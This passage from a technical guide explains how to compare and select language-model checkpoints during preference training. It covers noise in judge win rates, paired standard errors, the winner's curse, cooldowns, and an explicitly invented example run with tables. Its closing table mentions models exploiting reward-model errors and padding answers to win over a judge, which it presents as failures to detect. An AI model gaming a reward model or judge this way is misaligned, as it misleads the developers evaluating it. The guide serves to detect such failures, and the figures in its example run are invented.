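By contrast, the median answer from the model trained by GPT-6 Astra shrank from 519 tokens to 305. The model stayed level with NVIDIA's under style control, but went from 21 points behind to 93 behind without it. Either it had become more concise without its answers getting meaningfully worse, or it had dropped details that people wanted and the adjustment compensated for the loss. Huang and colleagues estimated the style effects separately for each arena, so the adjustment had also changed, with the coefficient for length rising from 0.17 to 0.39. Benchmarks offer little help in choosing between these explanations, since changes in benchmark scores across the ten models had no clear relationship with changes in human ratings.

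## How to compare checkpoints and pick one

Even with an unbiased judge, the ranking of checkpoints depends partly on luck, because each win rate comes from a limited set of prompts and usually one sampled answer per prompt. Different prompts would give slightly different win rates and perhaps a different best checkpoint.

### How much of a peak can be noise

With 805 prompts and a win rate near 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 805), or about 1.8 points. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent, the largest of the ten errors averages 1.54 standard errors. The highest-scoring checkpoint would therefore score, on average, about 2.7 points above its true win rate, which would look like a peak on a plot.

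In a real run, the errors in the checkpoints' win rates are correlated, because every checkpoint answers the same prompts and is compared with the same opposing answers. If the opponent does badly on many of those prompts, every checkpoint's win rate goes up, which doesn't change their order. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the best of ten equally good checkpoints would score about 1.9 points above the group's average, instead of 2.7.

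Paired comparison uses this shared error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends taking the difference between two models' scores on each question and calculating the standard error of those differences. Suppose checkpoints A and B get the same verdict on 605 of 805 prompts. On the other 200, A wins and B loses 115 times and the reverse happens 85 times, so A's win rate leads by 3.7 points. Treating the two win rates as separate measurements gives this lead a standard error of 2.5 points, so it could easily be due to chance. But only the 200 prompts with different verdicts contribute to the lead, and the paired standard error is about √200 / 805, or 1.8 points, which makes the lead just over two standard errors.

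A reduction of this size is typical. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Sida Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the standard error of a paired difference was usually about the same as that of one model's score. The paper also separates data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently each time. Every point on a checkpoint curve uses the same questions, so the curve shows only prediction noise. Even when the curve is smooth, the checkpoint that scores best on it may not do best on other prompts.

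Prediction noise was usually the larger of the two, and averaging reduces it. In one example, Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint on 500 programming tasks. The paired difference was 1.7 standard errors, and it rose to 3.5 when each run's results were averaged over five consecutive checkpoints. Averaging helps show which run or stretch of training is better, but not which of the five checkpoints is best. All of Wang's data come from tasks with correct answers, so judges' verdicts may behave differently.

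A developer can measure a single checkpoint more precisely by sampling several answers to each prompt. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is evenly spread, two answers per question reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half. More answers can never reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature (which makes answers less random) to get steadier scores, because this changes the model's behaviour. In another example, it also triples the variance that extra answers can't remove.

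*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows that the usual standard errors ignore uncertainty from the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions. In tests on safety and political ideology, these standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. Adding more prompts narrows the usual confidence interval without removing this error, so the interval misses the true value more often. Using the same judge and instructions for every checkpoint should cancel some of the error, but not a bias towards something that changes during training, such as response length.

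Small test sets are another problem. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual formulas for error bars are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred questions. A small set can also easily produce a peak, as a DPO experiment in the *1.5-Pints Technical Report* (2024) shows. It scored two versions of a small model on MT-Bench after each of five epochs. The best epoch was the second for one version, at 3.73 out of 10, and the fourth for the other, at 3.40. If scores on MT-Bench's 80 questions have a standard deviation of 2.5, the standard error is about 0.28, which is larger than the best epoch's lead over the runner-up (0.06 in one version and 0.10 in the other).

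A null test gives a rough estimate of the noise without a formula. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two samples from the same model, so the true difference is zero. A developer can do this by generating two sets of answers from one checkpoint and scoring them as if they came from different checkpoints. If the two sets differ by 2 points, a 2-point gain between different checkpoints could easily be noise. Because both sets answer the same prompts, the test measures only prediction noise, not the noise from the choice of prompts.

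### Why the best-looking checkpoint disappoints

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score favours luck as well as quality. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for this effect. Suppose the scores of ten checkpoints have a standard deviation of σ, and real differences in quality account for a fraction h² of their variance. The top checkpoint will score about 1.54σ above the average, but only a fraction h² of that lead reflects better quality.

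For example, suppose the checkpoints' true win rates have a standard deviation of 1 point and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.25 points, which is what remains in the 805-prompt case after the shared error cancels. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of 1.6 points, and h² is 0.39. The winner appears 2.5 points better than the average checkpoint but is really about 1 point better. The formula is only a guide because it treats the candidates as unrelated, and neighbouring checkpoints tend to be similar. Simulations in *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) suggest that a statistical correction can remove much of the inflation in a winner's score, although nearly tied models remain hard to rank.

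In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) measured how much scores varied between checkpoints of the same run, using 1,038 checkpoints from 75 completed training runs. The models had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and were trained on mathematics or common-sense reasoning. Within a run, the best checkpoint typically scored 3.5 points higher than the worst.

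Researchers split the test questions in half, picked the most accurate checkpoint on one half, and compared it with the run's last checkpoint on both halves. The chosen checkpoint was 1.33 points better on the half used for picking. On the other half it was only 0.05 points better, with a 95% interval from −0.22 to 0.34, so almost all of the apparent benefit of choosing a checkpoint had disappeared.

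When Chang and colleagues used separate validation data instead, picking by the accuracy of the model's answers beat picking by validation loss by about 0.7 points. But picking by accuracy still did no better than keeping the last checkpoint, and picking by validation loss did worse. Much of the evidence for judge scores compares them with validation loss, so they could beat it and still be no better than keeping the last checkpoint.

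Chang and colleagues' runs used supervised fine-tuning rather than preference training, and the learning rate fell steadily until the end, which favours the last checkpoint. Preference training can also do far more damage, as in Ono and colleagues' runs, where stopping near the peak would have helped a great deal. Chang and colleagues' result is a reason not to pick a checkpoint for a peak of a point or two, but it is weak evidence about declines as large as Ono and colleagues found.

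There seems to be no published split-half test of preference-training checkpoints. The closest evidence comes from Mahadik and colleagues, who checked whether their choice among nine DPO settings depended on which benchmarks they included. They repeatedly drew benchmarks at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and picked the winner again each time. With the four chat benchmarks, the original winner came first in 52% to 94% of the draws, depending on model size, compared with 11% for a random choice. With all eleven benchmarks, the range was 48% to 71%. The choice was much more stable than a random one but far from reliable, and this test doesn't include the noise within each benchmark.

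Some preference-training studies now guard against lucky scores by choosing a checkpoint on one set of prompts and reporting results on another. *What should post-training optimize?* (2026) scores a checkpoint every 25 steps on 128 fixed prompts, with 32 answers to each, and reports results on other prompts. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) goes further by treating near-ties as ties. It first keeps every checkpoint whose reward is statistically close to the best, then narrows the list to those with nearly the best length-corrected reward, and finally picks the one with the highest reward. Both procedures rely on a reward model's scores, so they don't protect against the reward model's mistakes.

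*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports results for twelve combinations of method, learning rate and training length on 224 prompts, and states that its intervals are not adjusted for choosing among configurations. It presents the grid as a sensitivity check and does not rank the settings, which is sensible with so few prompts.

### Reading an invented run

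The numbers in this example are invented. The opponent is the SFT model, so both judges' win rates start at 50% by definition. The first judge supplies the raw and length-controlled (LC) win rates. The second judge comes from another model family and compares answers of similar length. The evaluation uses 805 prompts. The learning rate falls linearly to zero at step 2,000.

| Step | Proxy reward | KL (nats) | Length (tokens) | Raw win rate | LC win rate | Second judge, matched length |
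|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 250 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 0.6 | 4 | 380 | 62% | 54% | 53% |
| 600 | 1.1 | 12 | 410 | 67% | 60% | 59% |
| 1,200 | 1.5 | 25 | 520 | 70% | 60% | 57% |
| 2,000 | 1.9 | 48 | 690 | 72% | 58% | 51% |

Proxy reward and raw win rate are highest at step 2,000. The LC win rate is tied for highest at steps 600 and 1,200, and the second judge's win rate is highest at step 600. KL is lowest before training, so picking the checkpoint with the lowest KL would mean not training. KL does show that the model kept moving away from the starting model. KL per token rises from about 0.01 to 0.07 nats, so longer answers account for only part of the increase in total KL.

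If the standard error of the difference between any two checkpoints is 1.8 points, as in the paired example, a difference has to be about 3.5 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. The next table gives the changes in percentage points, with those that aren't significant in brackets.

| Measure | 0 to 200 | 200 to 600 | 600 to 1,200 | 1,200 to 2,000 | 600 to 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
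| Raw win rate | +12 | +5 | (+3) | (+2) | +5 |
| LC win rate | +4 | +6 | (0) | (−2) | (−2) |
| Second judge | (+3) | +6 | (−2) | −6 | −8 |

Step 200 is undertrained. The clearest real improvement in the run comes between steps 200 and 600, when all three measures rise by 5 or 6 points while the answers grow by only 30 tokens. A developer watching only the raw win rate might have stopped at step 200, because more than half of the eventual gain had come by then, along with a 52% increase in length.

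Steps 600 and 1,200 are too close to tell apart. Step 600 leads by 2 points with the second judge, and detecting a difference that small four times out of five would take about 4,900 prompts. Under the same assumptions, having the judge compare the two checkpoints' answers directly gives about the same precision as comparing each with the SFT model, with half as many verdicts.

A developer who can't test more prompts needs a rule for breaking ties. *PragReST* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to train models to understand implied meaning, breaks ties in favor of the later checkpoint because it has received more of the training signal. For preference training, the earlier checkpoint is usually safer. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, training for twice the ideal time loses more than training for half of it. Step 600 also has shorter answers than step 1,200 and half the KL.

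The two judges give conflicting results for step 2,000. The second judge rates it barely better than the SFT model, but its LC rate under the first judge is only 2 points below the peak. The first judge may favour something other than length, such as headings, or it may have labelled the training data. The length correction may also have failed, because the answers are nearly three times as long as the SFT model's. Or the second judge may undervalue useful detail.

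A fairly small test with human raters can settle this. If the second judge is right, they should prefer step 600's answers to step 2,000's about 58% of the time. A test with 300 comparisons has a standard error of 2.9 points and roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting such a preference. Meanwhile, the developer should use step 600 and measure its win rate again on new prompts. Step 600 was chosen partly for its 59% win rate, so that figure is probably a little too high.

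In real experiments, the best stopping point can also depend on the metric. In an early DPO experiment in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), validation loss was lowest after one epoch, but reward was slightly higher after half an epoch. The researchers kept the one-epoch model.

### When the learning rate has not finished falling

At step 600 of the invented run, the learning rate is still 70% of its peak, ignoring warm-up, so the weights are still making large and partly random movements. Lowering the rate usually lets them settle, so a shorter run that had lowered its rate by step 600 might have produced a better model than this checkpoint. For this reason, *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) warns against treating a mid-run checkpoint as the end of a shorter run.

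Most of the evidence for lowering the learning rate over a run comes from pretraining. *Straight to Zero* (2025) found that lowering it linearly to zero gave better models than keeping it constant. In a reinforcement learning experiment in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026), the size of the benefit depended on the constant rate used for comparison. Runs with higher learning rates improved quickly and then stalled. A falling rate ended 0.035 higher than a constant rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ and was ahead in 23 of 24 repetitions, but only 0.004 higher than a constant rate half as large, a difference that could be due to chance. A plateau at a high learning rate may therefore come from the schedule rather than the limits of the training data.

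A model can also look fully trained because its learning-rate schedule is almost finished. In the invented run, the last 800 steps make up 40% of the training but account for only 16% of the learning rate summed over all steps. If all the curves had flattened there, the most likely reason would be that the updates had become too small to change the model much, and a longer schedule might have produced further gains.

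A developer can compare the step-600 and step-1,200 checkpoints as finished models by running a cooldown branch from each. This means loading the saved checkpoint, including the optimiser's state, and reducing the learning rate to zero over perhaps 120 steps. The two branches take 240 extra steps in total. Retraining for 600 steps would not test the step-600 checkpoint fairly, because a new run would need about 1,020 steps to match the total learning rate that checkpoint has already received. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) found in pretraining that a constant rate followed by a short cooldown can replace a full decay schedule.

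Averaging the weights of several neighbouring checkpoints needs no further training. In *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025), averaged checkpoints from a long speech-recognition run performed about as well as a shorter run whose learning rate fell faster. The benefit shrank once the learning rate had reached zero. In the 2024 pretraining experiments, averaging narrowed the gap with a proper cooldown but didn't close it. If an averaged model clearly beats the checkpoints it came from, that suggests the learning-rate schedule limited their performance.

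### Patterns that mislead

Measurements taken during training often don't directly show whether the reward model is overrating the answers. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training an assistant, tracks the training reward, the reward on held-out prompts and the average answer length, all of which have this weakness. It also compares Arena-Hard win rates before and after this stage of training, which gives a more independent check.

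DPO's own training statistics can fail to reveal that a checkpoint is badly damaged. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) tested 16 DPO settings on a tool-using agent, and one setting reduced the agent's score on banking tasks to 0.01. The gap between the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected answers was a poor guide to such failures. A negative implicit reward on the preferred answers was a better warning sign. This may not hold for ordinary preference data, where preferred answers often become less likely anyway. In this study, the researchers had used the benchmark's annotations to check the pairs for correctness, so making the preferred answers less likely was more clearly harmful.

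The right checkpoint also depends on what training comes next. Ettinger and colleagues found that controlling answer length during DPO lowered Olmo 3's benchmark scores at that stage but gave a better model after reinforcement learning. If another stage is planned, a short trial of it from two or three checkpoints is more informative than their current scores.

The table lists patterns that can make a model look finished too soon or keep looking better after it has started to get worse.

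| Risk | Pattern | Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undertrained, looks finished | Length and raw win rate jump together, then the win rate flattens | The early gain from length hides slower gains in quality | Compare checkpoints from the flat stretch at matched length |
| Undertrained, looks finished | The win rate against the SFT model is above 90% | Further gains barely change the score | Compare the checkpoints with each other |
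| Undertrained, looks finished | Scores flatten while the learning rate is high | Large updates keep the weights from settling | Run short cooldowns from two checkpoints |
| Undertrained, looks finished | Every curve flattens as the learning rate nears zero | The updates are too small to change much | Train with a longer schedule |
| Undertrained, looks finished | KL is low and the win rate is weak | Training has barely changed the model | Try a higher learning rate or a smaller β |
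| Undertrained, looks finished | Each checkpoint gains a point or less | The test is too small to detect steady progress | Use paired differences and more prompts |
| Overtrained, looks better | Proxy reward keeps rising on held-out prompts | The model is exploiting the reward model's errors | Use a judge that had no part in training |
| Overtrained, looks better | Raw win rate and length keep rising | The judge favours padding | Match lengths, then ask people to compare the answers |
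| Overtrained, looks better | The judge that labelled the data reports steady gains | The model has learned that judge's biases | Get human labels for both checkpoints |
| Overtrained, looks better | DPO's reward accuracy keeps rising | Probability is moving to answers outside the data | Score newly written answers |
| Overtrained, looks better | Chat scores rise | Mathematics, programming or safety may be getting worse | Run those tests on every candidate |
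| Overtrained, looks better | One late checkpoint scores well above its neighbours | Luck | Score it again on new prompts |
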